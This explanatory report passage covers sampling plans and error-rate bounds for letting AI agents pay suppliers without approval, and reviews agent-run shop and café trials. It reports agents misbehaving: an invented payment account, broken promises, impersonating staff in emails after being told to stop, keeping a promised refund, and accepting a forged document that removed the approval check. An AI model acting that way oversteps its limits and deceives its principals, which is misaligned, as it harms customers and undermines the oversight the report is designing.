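A company could borrow from the European design by setting a maximum error rate for each payment limit, having someone independent check the figures, and lowering the limit automatically if errors exceed that rate. Deciding these rules in advance would make it harder for a manager who likes the agent to explain away bad results.

However, the company can't waive the bank's own check, because only a payment provider can use the exemptions. The provider's risk analysis may flag an agent's payment as suspicious, for example if it comes from an unfamiliar server at three in the morning. The bank might then ask for a fingerprint, which the agent can't supply. The exemption for risk analysis also covers payments only up to €500, so the $6,000 order for monitors would need another exemption, such as the one for company systems.

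The most serious mismatch is that the European rate counts fraud but not mistaken purchases. If an agent orders the wrong printer part, the payment adds nothing to the rate. A company has to count every kind of wrong payment, so it would need different limits. At the median company in APQC's data, 1.5% of payments were duplicate or erroneous. If those payments were of average size, they would make up 1.5% of the value paid, more than eleven times the 0.13% limit for cards, before counting any fraud.

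Mistaken purchases are also harder to count than fraudulent ones. A cardholder who sees a stranger's purchase on a statement usually complains, but a supplier that receives a double payment may say nothing. A company that counts only complaints will underestimate its error rate, so someone has to examine a sample of the payments.

Measuring errors by value can also hide problems with small payments. Suppose an agent correctly pays $1 million in rent and spends $10,000 on supplies, of which $1,000 is wrong. Its overall error rate is about 0.1%, which would qualify for the €100 band, even though a tenth of its spending on supplies was wrong. The company should therefore calculate separate rates for rent and supplies, just as European law requires separate rates for cards and credit transfers.

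Most companies also make too few payments to estimate such a low rate. In the worked example, the provider's €240,000 of fraud would be about 3,200 payments of average size, enough for a fairly steady quarterly rate. If an agent makes 500 payments of $1,000 in a quarter, a single error raises its rate from 0% to 0.2%, which is well over the limit.

The European rules also respond too slowly to catch an agent's errors. A provider's fraud rate covers many customers and many thieves, so it usually changes gradually, but one model update can make an agent repeat the same error on every invoice. An agent that pays 100 invoices each working day would make about 13,000 payments in two quarters. A company should restore human approval as soon as it finds a serious or repeated error, and use the quarterly rate only to decide whether an agent that seems to work well can keep its limit.

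## Factory inspection plans: how many clean payments justify fewer checks

Even after reviewers have checked 300 of an agent's payments and found no errors, the agent's error rate could still be nearly 1%. Factories that inspect parts have worked with this kind of uncertainty since the 1940s. They have rules for inspecting less while quality is good and more when it falls, and a company can adapt these rules to payments.

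### What a clean record proves

Suppose each payment has the same chance *e* of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that *n* payments in a row are all correct is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* were 1%, an agent would have about a 5% chance of making 300 correct payments in a row. So after 300 clean payments, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1%. The true rate could be higher, but a higher rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time.

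To find the bound for any *n*, set (1 − *e*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so

*e* ≈ 3/*n*

The bound is 1% after 300 clean payments and 0.1% after 3,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for use with more than 30 cases.

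With fewer cases, it's better to solve the equation exactly. Taneja and Weber (2026) did this in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* for a rule that lets a coding agent act alone after ten clean approvals. The upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 25.9%, so ten clean approvals aren't enough to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. This doesn't mean that the next action has a 25.9% chance of failing. Their company sells software for deciding when agents can stop asking for approval, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

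A company doesn't have to start again if it finds an error. It can use a higher bound and collect more payments:

| Errors found in *n* payments | 95% upper bound | Payments needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 470 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 780 |

These figures assume that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share *c*, the formula bounds only the rate of errors they catch, and the agent's actual error rate could be as high as 3/(*c* × *n*). If reviewers catch half the errors, 300 payments with no errors found give a bound of 2%. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the bound is about 7%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 2,200 such payments.

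Some errors also surface only weeks later, for example when a supplier's statement arrives. A company should therefore wait until it has had time to reconcile a payment before counting it as clean.

Even a low bound on the failure rate allows some losses. Taneja and Weber point out that an agent with a 0.5% failure rate would fail about five times in 1,000 unattended actions and have a 99.3% chance of failing at least once.

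### Waiting for a lucky run

The 3/*n* formula assumes that the company chose *n* in advance. If it restarts the count after every error until it gets 300 clean payments in a row, every agent eventually passes. An agent with a 1% error rate would need about 1,900 payments on average. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which applies the formula to an agent's conversations with customers, therefore treats the 95% figure as approximate when someone checks after every conversation.

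A simple correction is to limit the number of attempts and make each one harder. If the company allows four attempts, it can accept a 1.25% chance of a lucky run in each instead of 5%. The formula becomes 4.4/*n*, so each attempt needs about 440 clean payments.

Restarting the count after a failure also increases the number of approvals needed. Taneja and Weber calculate that a tolerance of 0.5% requires 598 clean actions in a row, and that an agent that fails exactly 0.5% of the time would need an average of 3,807 approvals to get there. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time would need an average of about 820.

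A company can also overestimate an agent's reliability by choosing the rule after seeing the results. Suppose all the agent's errors were on payments above $700, so the company lets the agent make payments up to $700 without approval. The record below $700 is clean partly because the company chose the cutoff to exclude the errors. *READY or Not* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing the cutoff using one set of cases, fixing it, and then calculating the bound from 375 others.

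Statisticians have developed methods that remain valid however often someone looks at the data. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), nobody had yet applied them to the evidence that organisations use to oversee automated decisions. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested one such method on a model that got about 28% of a stream of healthcare exam questions wrong. With a 30% limit on errors, the method let the model answer between 2.3 and 5.5 times as often as three more cautious methods did. With limits of 20% and 25%, none of the ten methods tested could let the model answer while reliably staying within the limit. A 30% limit is far too high for payments, and verifying a 0.1% limit would take far more data.

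### Dodge's plan

In 1943, Harold Dodge, one of the founders of statistical quality control, published a plan for inspecting items as they come off a production line. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives its rules and formulas. For payments, it would work like this:

1. Review every payment until *i* in a row are correct.
2. Then review only a random fraction *f*.
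3. When a reviewer finds a wrong payment, go back to reviewing every payment.

If the error rate is *e*, the average fraction of payments reviewed is

*F* = *f* / [*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *e*)ⁱ]

If reviewers catch and correct every error they see, the fraction of payments that go out wrong is

*A* = *e*(1 − *F*)

Suppose *i* is 300 and *f* is 10%. If 1 payment in 500 is wrong, full review lasts about 410 payments on average, and sampling then lasts about 5,000, of which people review 500. People therefore review about 910 of every 5,410 payments, or 17%. If 1 payment in 50 is wrong, the agent rarely makes 300 correct payments in a row, so people review 98% of payments.

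| Agent's error rate | Payments reviewed | Payments that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% | 0.09% |
| 0.2% | 17% | 0.17% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 0.33% |
| 0.7% | 48% | 0.37% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.31% |
| 2% | 98% | 0.04% |

No more than about 0.37% of payments go out wrong in the long run, however bad the agent is. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much money a wrong payment loses, as in the break-even rule. If a wrong payment loses $600, the worst case is an average loss of about $2.20 per payment. If it loses $50,000, the average is about $180, and the company should look for a better check.

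At a low error rate, the plan directly prevents little loss. If 1 payment in 500 is wrong, reviewers see 17% of the payments and so stop only 17% of the errors. The sample is mainly useful for detecting whether the agent gets worse.

The company doesn't need to make a new decision to return to full review, because it chose *i* and *f* in advance. But the payment system, not the agent, has to make the switch, by holding every payment for review as soon as a reviewer records an error. If the agent decided which payments needed review, a faulty agent could keep making payments that nobody checked.

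### How quickly sampling finds a problem

With a 10% sample, an average of nine wrong payments go out unreviewed before a reviewer finds one. This number doesn't depend on the error rate, because each wrong payment has a 1 in 10 chance of being in the sample. A higher error rate means the nine go out sooner. About 5% of the time, at least 28 go out before a reviewer finds one.

| Fraction reviewed | Wrong payments missed before the first find, perfect reviewer | The same, if the reviewer catches half |
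|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 9 |
| 10% | 9 | 19 |
| 5% | 19 | 39 |
| 1% | 99 | 199 |

A company can choose what fraction of payments to check by deciding how quickly it needs to notice a problem. Suppose it wants a 95% chance of finding at least one error within 500 payments if the agent's error rate jumps to 5%. By Dodge's method, it should check about 12% of payments.

Careless reviewers weaken the plan more than the table suggests, because they also end full review too early. If the agent's error rate is 2% and reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, the agent often gets 300 approvals in a row. People end up reviewing only 20% of payments, compared with 98% if they caught every error, and 1.9% of payments go out wrong instead of 0.04%. The company would see few errors and low review costs, and might conclude that the plan was working well.

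### After one error

Hryniewicz considers the plan's weakest point to be its return to full inspection after a single defect, because inspectors' workload keeps changing. At 100 payments a working day and a 0.2% error rate, a company would alternate between about ten weeks of sampling and about four days of full review.

Recording one wrong payment commits the company to at least 300 reviews, which cost $900 at $3 each, so a reviewer who finds a $12 overpayment might prefer to correct it without recording it. Somebody who neither does the reviews nor answers for their cost should therefore decide what counts as an error.

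Dodge and his colleague Torrey published two milder versions in 1951. In one, inspectors return to full inspection after a defect only if they find another within a set number of further checks, often the same *i*. An agent with a 0.2% error rate would have about a 45% chance of another error in its next 300 reviewed payments. In the other version, inspectors also check the four items right after a defect and return to full inspection immediately if any of them is bad. This adds few checks and suits software, which tends to repeat its mistakes.

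Under a later plan, inspectors also check the rest of the segment that a defective item came from. For an AI agent, this would mean checking the payments it made just before the error, some of which the company may still be able to recover.

### Switching rules in the ISO standard

Factories often inspect batches instead of a continuous stream. *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out how to do this. It applies to records and administrative procedures as well as goods, so a company could treat each weekly payment run as a batch.

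Inspectors check a sample from each batch and accept or refuse the batch according to how many defects they find. Recent results then determine how strict the next inspection is. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the thresholds:

| Change | When it happens |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened inspection | Inspectors refuse 2 of 5 or fewer batches in a row |
| Tightened back to normal | They accept 5 batches in a row |
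| Tightened to no more sampling | They refuse 5 batches during tightened inspection |
| Normal to reduced inspection | A score based on recent results reaches 30 |
| Reduced back to normal | They refuse 1 batch |

ISO describes tighter inspection as automatic protection for the buyer, and reduced inspection as an incentive for the supplier to keep quality high. An AI agent doesn't pay for inspections, but its provider could have the same incentive if the contract made the provider pay for extra reviews.

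Sampling also stops if quality stays poor under tightened inspection, and doesn't resume until the supplier improves its process. Dodge's basic plan has no such rule, so a company using it could review nearly every payment a bad agent makes for years. A company should set a point at which it stops using the agent and fixes it.

The 2026 edition adds a procedure for skipping whole batches. According to ISO's 2025 final draft, inspectors can start skipping after ten good batches, and then inspect two in every five, chosen at random. For payments, checking a few in every run seems safer, because an agent that went wrong at the start of a skipped run could repeat the error all week.

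### Promotion rules for AI agents

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI, proposes similar rules for AI agents. It promotes an agent after three, five or eight work cycles, depending on the level, if its error rate is low enough and it has made no critical errors. One critical error demotes it immediately, and any team member can demote it without formal approval. Teams without past data start by sampling 20% of the work.

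Relaxing checks slowly and restoring them quickly makes sense for payments, but the number of clean cycles is a poor measure of evidence. If an agent makes ten payments per cycle, eight clean cycles contain only 80 payments, and its error rate could still be nearly 4%.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) bases promotion on how often people correct the agent. The correction rate must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three periods earlier, and a person must authorise the promotion. Demotion is automatic. Read literally, the requirement to improve would prevent an agent that never needed correcting from ever being promoted. A fixed limit would be enough, provided the company also checks how carefully people are reviewing.

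*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes random audits of whether staff understand the research that AI does for them. If a quarter of the audits would fail, 17 are enough for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If a payment agent gets 1 payment in 500 wrong, a 99% chance of finding an error requires reviewing about 2,300 payments. A small monthly audit can therefore find a common problem but will usually miss a rare one.

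### Weighting the sample by amount

Dodge's plan treats every item alike, but payments vary in size. Suppose an agent makes 990 payments of $200 and 10 of $50,000 in a quarter, or $698,000 in total. If one of the large payments is wrong, the error rate is 0.1% by count but about 7% by value. A random 10% sample has only a 1 in 10 chance of including that payment.

Auditors deal with this by sampling dollars instead of payments, a method called monetary-unit sampling. They treat the payments as one continuous line of dollars, select dollars at equal intervals from a random starting point, and examine each payment that contains a selected dollar. With 100 selections, the interval here is $6,980. The sample is certain to include all ten $50,000 payments, while each $200 payment has about a 3% chance of being included. Reviewers examine about 38 payments instead of 100.

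The 3/*n* formula then applies to dollars. If all the sampled payments are correct, the company can be 95% confident that no more than 3% of the $698,000, or about $21,000, was wrong. If a $200 payment in the sample should have been $150, auditors assume the same 25% error applies to the whole interval the payment represents, and estimate an overpayment of about $1,700.

The method rarely selects small payments, and it is bad at finding underpayments, because paying too little makes a payment less likely to be sampled. A company should therefore also review a few payments chosen without regard to size. An agent that makes a mistake on a $200 invoice might make the same mistake on a $50,000 invoice.

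### Repeated errors

Clean payments are weaker evidence when they resemble each other. In Rupawalla's simulated banks, Grok made no unauthorised payments in 67 attempts, which gives an upper bound of about 4% on its rate of unauthorised payments. But those attempts came from only nine tasks. If Grok always handled a given task the same way, the 67 attempts would count as nine trials, and the bound would be 28%.

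Errors also repeat. GPT-6.1 Sol made 13 payments without approval or in the wrong amount, and five of those were the same payment, made for $20.47 less than the approved amount each time. Taneja and Weber therefore treat the number of clean actions they require as a minimum.

For supplier invoices, a company could count suppliers as well as payments. If 300 clean invoices came from 30 suppliers, and the agent handles all of a supplier's invoices the same way, the upper bound on the error rate is nearer 10% than 1%. The company could let the agent pay those 30 suppliers without approval and keep reviewing invoices from others.

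### When the past record stops applying

A good record on one kind of payment may not carry over to another. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) gave 12 AI systems 80 payment tasks each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed all 27 tasks about keeping to a budget, but only 7 of the 26 in which someone tried to trick it. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 also completed all the budget tasks, but failed only one of those involving tricks. A company that used only the budget results to decide which model needed fewer checks would have missed this difference.

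Companies should therefore keep separate records for different kinds of payment, as ISO requires for different production processes. Tracking errors separately for each part of a payment can also help. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate error limit for each type of field, because an acceptable average can hide failures in a rare but dangerous field, such as the recipient or account number. If an agent fills in ten fields on each of 1,000 payments and gets ten account numbers wrong, only 0.1% of the fields are wrong, but 1% of the payments go to the wrong account.

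Ten categories need 3,000 clean payments in total for each to have a bound of 1%, and some would take years to fill. Each category also adds another chance of promoting a bad agent by luck. Taneja and Weber calculate that about five of 100 separate records would wrongly qualify if the agent were exactly at the limit on all of them. A company with a few hundred payments a month probably needs three or four categories, chosen by how the payments could go wrong.

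A new model, a new prompt or a different invoice format can also make the record obsolete. *Bellman Language Models* restarts the count when the mix of tasks changes. If the count also restarted with each model update, an agent that makes 80 payments a month and is updated every quarter would never reach 300, because it would make only 240 payments between updates.

One way round this is to run the new version on old invoices before it handles any money. *Soei* (2026) proposes overseeing coding agents by rerunning past tasks and automatically withdrawing autonomy if an update makes the results worse. If a payment agent gives the right answer on 300 stored invoices, including every one that earlier versions got wrong, the company can shorten the period of full review. It shouldn't skip that period, because new invoices may not look like the old ones.

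For the same reason, a company should never stop its random sampling, even after a good year.

### Fraudsters who know the plan

Dodge assumed that defects occur at random and at a steady rate. *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proved that the plan still limits outgoing defects without that assumption, but the limit is higher. Hryniewicz describes the worst case as an "evil demon" that knows which stage the inspection is in.

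With *i* at 300 and *f* at 10%, the demon would send 300 good payments to end full review, and then only bad ones. On average, reviewers would catch the tenth bad payment, after nine had gone out. In the long run, 9 of every 310 payments, or 2.9%, would go out wrong, about eight times the 0.37% limit for random errors.

Few fraudsters would be that well informed, but a supplier could learn from faster payments that the company had stopped reviewing everything. A company can make this harder by paying reviewed and unreviewed invoices on the same schedule, and by choosing the sample at random instead of taking every tenth payment. It should also hide the selection from the agent, since someone might trick the agent into revealing it.

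Random sampling doesn't help much against a single large theft. A 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing a forged $40,000 invoice, and the thief may need to succeed only once. A sample weighted by payment amount would probably include the invoice, but if the review happens after payment, the money may already be gone.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

All the bounds depend on the catch rate, which a company can estimate by planting wrong payments among the real ones. If reviewers find 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 46%. At 46%, 300 seemingly clean payments give a bound of 2.2%, compared with 1.7% at 60%.

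Weber and Taneja recommend repeating such tests regularly, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests also reusing real past cases. Someone works out the right answer to each case without time pressure, and the company then checks whether reviewers reach it under their normal workload. The paper also recommends leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that they keep the skills they need to judge the agent's work.

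AI reviewers need the same tests. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written drafts, some with planted errors. It caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one item, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The researchers also told it how common errors were, that a lookup took three minutes, and that a missed error would waste ten hours. Checking was worth the time if more than 4.5% of lines were wrong. In almost every review, Claude checked either everything or nothing, and it switched from nothing to everything near that error rate.

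An AI reviewer that knows the agent has a low error rate might check nothing, which is roughly what Deming's all-or-none rule recommends. That would defeat the purpose of a sample, because unchecked payments would count toward the agent's clean record. A company that uses an AI reviewer should tell it to check each sampled payment fully and shouldn't tell it how often the agent is wrong.

### Payments that the company can't get back

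A factory inspector can replace a bad part before it leaves the building. A company can likewise correct a bad payment before it goes out, but only if it holds the sampled payments until someone has reviewed them. Unsampled payments go out without review, and the company won't be able to recover some of those made in error.

Taneja and Weber's system always requires approval for irreversible actions, because a clean record doesn't make them reversible. Such actions make up 13 of its 33 types of action and include deleting repositories and changing who has access. This rule is too strict for payments, since some irreversible payments are worth only a few cents.

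It makes more sense to exclude from sampling the payments that are both hard to recover and large enough to harm the company. However clean the agent's record, a company might always require a phone call before a first payment to a new account, a change of bank details, or any wire above $10,000. It would then sample the remaining payments and cap the total the agent can send between reviews. If each payment is at most $500 and the company samples 10%, it would miss nine errors on average before a reviewer finds one, for an average loss of at most $4,500.

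## Project Vend and Project Deal: what agents did when trusted with money

In 2025 and 2026, AI agents ran several small shops and a café with real money. Many of their losses came from prices, discounts and refunds, which a reviewer who checks only outgoing payments wouldn't see.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

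Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler, without Claudius knowing, and received the orders it emailed.

The shop lost money. The steepest loss came after Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes, a running joke among the staff, and sold them for less than it had paid. It had quoted prices without research. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to pay into a made-up account on Venmo, a payment app.

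Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items, including one of the cubes. An employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff because staff made up nearly all the customers. Claudius agreed and later announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A company shouldn't treat an agent's promise to correct a mistake as evidence that the agent has corrected it.

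### Better tools, and a manager that usually said yes

Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), covers the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had a system for tracking customers and orders, an inventory list showing what each item had cost, and a browser for comparing suppliers. It could also send payment links, so customers could pay before Claudius ordered anything. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

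Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures. It had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both were more realistic. It's hard to say how much each change helped, because Anthropic kept altering the model, tools and instructions during the trial, and the staff had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

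Claudius still couldn't make payments itself, because Anthropic wanted it to always check with a person before buying. Project Vend therefore shows how much can go wrong while people approve purchases, but not what happens when a company drops approval for each payment.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop it from giving so much away. Cash announced that all financial decisions needed its approval and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and granted about eight times as many.

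That ratio doesn't prove that Cash was careless, because some of the requests may have been reasonable. Stronger evidence is that refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though each gave up the full price of a sale, whereas a discount gave up only part of it. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Cash.

Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. They also chatted, sometimes all night, about subjects such as "eternal transcendence". The automated approver in Claude Code, which did much better, never receives the agent's explanations. A company that uses one agent to approve another's payments should likewise keep the two agents from talking and give the approver its own evidence, such as the order and the supplier's record.

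### Contracts and forged authority

An engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for onions in January. Cash proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the shop would pay the difference if the price had risen. If the price had doubled to $1.30 a pound, the shop would have owed $260. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

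No money would have moved when the shop made the contract, so a spending cap wouldn't have blocked it. For the same reason, a cap wouldn't have blocked Claudius's offer to pay an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge against shoplifters. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum.

Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to break the system. According to Futurism, the agent began with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business failed. The Journal's account, quoted on the forum Hacker News, describes a forged document saying the company's board had suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed it to Cash, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything in the machine became free.

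The forgery was an attack on the approval process. The equivalent in a company would be a fake email announcing that the finance director has raised the agent's limit to $50,000. The payment system should accept such a change only from a signed-in person who is authorized to make it, whatever documents the agent has received.

### A store and a café in 2026

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. Its San Francisco store, Andon Market, opened on 10 April 2026 under Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. Luna had a corporate credit card and $100,000. By September it had $60,000 left, and its sales were far below the cost of running the model, according to a reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

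Luna ordered too many candles and toilet seat covers, but its main problem seems to be that few people want what it sells. Backlund of Andon Labs, quoted by RetailOwner, thinks Luna can buy stock, set reasonable prices and find staff, but may lack the strategic sense to turn a profit. If so, the store could run out of money even if a reviewer checked every payment and found nothing wrong.

It isn't clear how independent Luna is. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs describes its businesses as having no human decision-makers. The reporter who visited the store wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions and that one clerk felt almost as if he were running the store himself.

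In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, has managed a café since mid-April. The café started with more than $21,000. By May it had less than $5,000 left and had made about $5,700 in sales, though much of the money went on one-time set-up costs (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Six months later, it still had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). A company working out what it saves by dropping human approval should subtract the cost of running the agent, which supplier invoices don't include.

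Mona also made purchases that anyone in the kitchen would have questioned. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), an Andon Labs employee suspected that Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted into the text the model could process. A purchasing system that showed Mona its stock and open orders each time would have reduced the waste from such forgetting.

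Agents can forget rules as well as orders. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. An agent could also forget a spending limit that exists only in its notes.

Mona also sent emails in employees' names, which is a more serious problem for payments. It wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. After someone told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. If a company lets managers approve payments by replying to an email, an agent that can send email in their names could approve its own payments. Requiring a fingerprint or passkey,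 as Stripe's Link wallet does, would prevent that.

### Project Deal: bargaining for Anthropic's staff

In December 2025, Anthropic let agents buy and sell employees' belongings for a week without asking anyone to approve a deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) explains that Claude first interviewed each of 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each volunteer had a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers, bargained in ordinary language and closed the deals, and the volunteers met afterwards to exchange the goods.

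The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants' ratings averaged close to 4. Of those surveyed, 46% said they would pay for such a service. Anthropic still says it doesn't recommend using agents this way outside an experiment.

One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He would presumably have refused if the agent had asked him, but an accounts clerk checking the price against his budget would have approved it.

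Anthropic ran three other versions of the market, which didn't lead to real exchanges. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. In one case, a seller sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

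Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on approval to catch poor prices. Survey participants saw the results of all four markets, in which 161 items sold at least twice, so many of them could have compared prices, but they still rated the two models' deals as equally fair. The extra $2.45 that Haiku paid was about 12% of the average price of $20.05. If a company's agent overpaid by the same proportion on $100,000 of purchases a year, the company would lose roughly $12,000 a year, though no individual payment would look wrong. The loss would probably be smaller for office supplies, because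 their prices are easier to look up than a used bike's.

Buyers who asked their agents to negotiate aggressively paid no less than others, so a company would probably do better to require competing quotes and have software compare them.

### How often agents make mistakes

None of these trials provides an error rate, because the published accounts don't give both the total number of purchases and the number that were wrong. The sums were small, there were only a few sites, and newer models have replaced most of the ones used. Many of the customers were AI company employees or journalists who enjoyed causing trouble. A supplier's accounts department is less likely to forge board minutes, but a professional fraudster has more to gain and may try harder.

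Tests with a fixed set of tasks give better numbers for current models, such as the 16% rate of unauthorised payments in Rupawalla's simulated banks. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell for most of the tricks and Claude Fable 5.2 for only one. The weakness that made Claudius give away its stock therefore remains in some current models and has become much rarer in others. Fable's one failure in 26 is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17% on tasks like these. Both tests used deliberately difficult cases, so neither predicts how often an agent would mishandle a routine invoice.

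Commercial judgement is harder to score as right or wrong, so Andon Labs measures it in money. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which an agent runs a vending business for a year, with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000. Claude Opus 4.6 ended with $8,017, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 came first in a later contest between three models, with an average of $11,182. Competition may have lowered that average, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

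Opus 4.6 also made the opposite mistake to Claudius. It promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". An agent told to save cash might similarly fail to pay a supplier. Reviewers would not see the missing payment among the agent's proposed payments, so the company would have to check suppliers' statements to find it.

The shops and the café are more useful for finding failures like these than for estimating how common they are. Someone designing a payment test would probably include a duplicate invoice, but might not think of an onion contract or an agent writing emails in its colleagues' names.

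### Which checks would have stopped the failures

The table sorts the main failures by the four kinds of wrong payment and gives the likely effect of each check. The categories fit loosely because some failures involved money coming in or a promise to pay later.

| Failure | Kind | Approval of each payment | Spending cap | Procedural rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented Venmo account | Wrong payee | No, customers were paying | No | Software supplies the account details |
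| Onion contract and job offer | Outside authority | Only once payment was due | Limits what the agent can pay, but not what the company owes | A person signs all contracts |
| Cubes sold below cost | Authorised but unwanted | Unlikely, since the loss came at the sale | Limits the stock at risk | Checkout refuses prices below cost |
| Eggs for a café with no stove | Authorised but unwanted | Yes, if the kitchen staff approve | Unlikely, since eggs are cheap | Software compares orders with the menu |
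| Duplicate snowboard | Authorised but unwanted | Yes, if the owner approves | No, it fitted the budget | Agent asks what the buyer already owns |
| Worse prices from a weaker model | Authorised but unwanted | No, participants thought them fair | No | Agent gets competing quotes |
| Forged board document | Fraud | No, the shop was giving goods away | Only if it also covers giveaways | Only named people can change authority |

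Approval works best when the approver knows what the purchase is for. A barista would have refused the eggs, and the snowboard's owner would have refused a second one. A company that keeps approval for some purchases should therefore have whoever will use the goods approve them.

The procedural rules look best in the table partly because it's easy to write a rule after a failure. Nobody at Anthropic would have thought to ban onion futures in advance, but a general rule that a person signs every contract would have covered them. A minimum price would have protected the cubes and everything else in the fridge. Such rules have to be built into the checkout or payment software, since Claudius went back to offering discounts within days of renouncing them.

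A spending cap would have prevented few of these mistakes, though it would have limited the cost of some. The cap also needs to cover the other ways an agent can give money away. An agent that can spend $500 a month but issue unlimited refunds and credits can give away much more than $500. Refunds and credits grew when Cash cut back on discounts, so a company should set one limit for all three.

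## A staged plan for one company's supplier payments

Suppose a company makes 10,000 supplier payments a month. Its AI agent proposes each payment and a clerk approves it. At three minutes per payment, the clerks spend 500 hours a month on approvals, which costs $30,000 at $60 an hour. The company wants to stop requiring approval for some of these payments, one type at a time.

### Where the time and the losses are

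The company sorts its payments by size. The average losses in the table are assumptions, net of any money the company recovers.

| Group | Payments a month | Average loss from a wrong payment | Hours to review all | Hours to review 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under $500) | 7,000 | $100 | 350 | 35 |
| Medium ($500 to $5,000) | 2,500 | $600 | 125 | 12.5 |
| Large (above $5,000) | 500 | $5,000 | 25 | 2.5 |

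The clerks need 185 hours to review a random 10% of the small payments and every larger payment. Sampling the medium payments too reduces this to about 73 hours.

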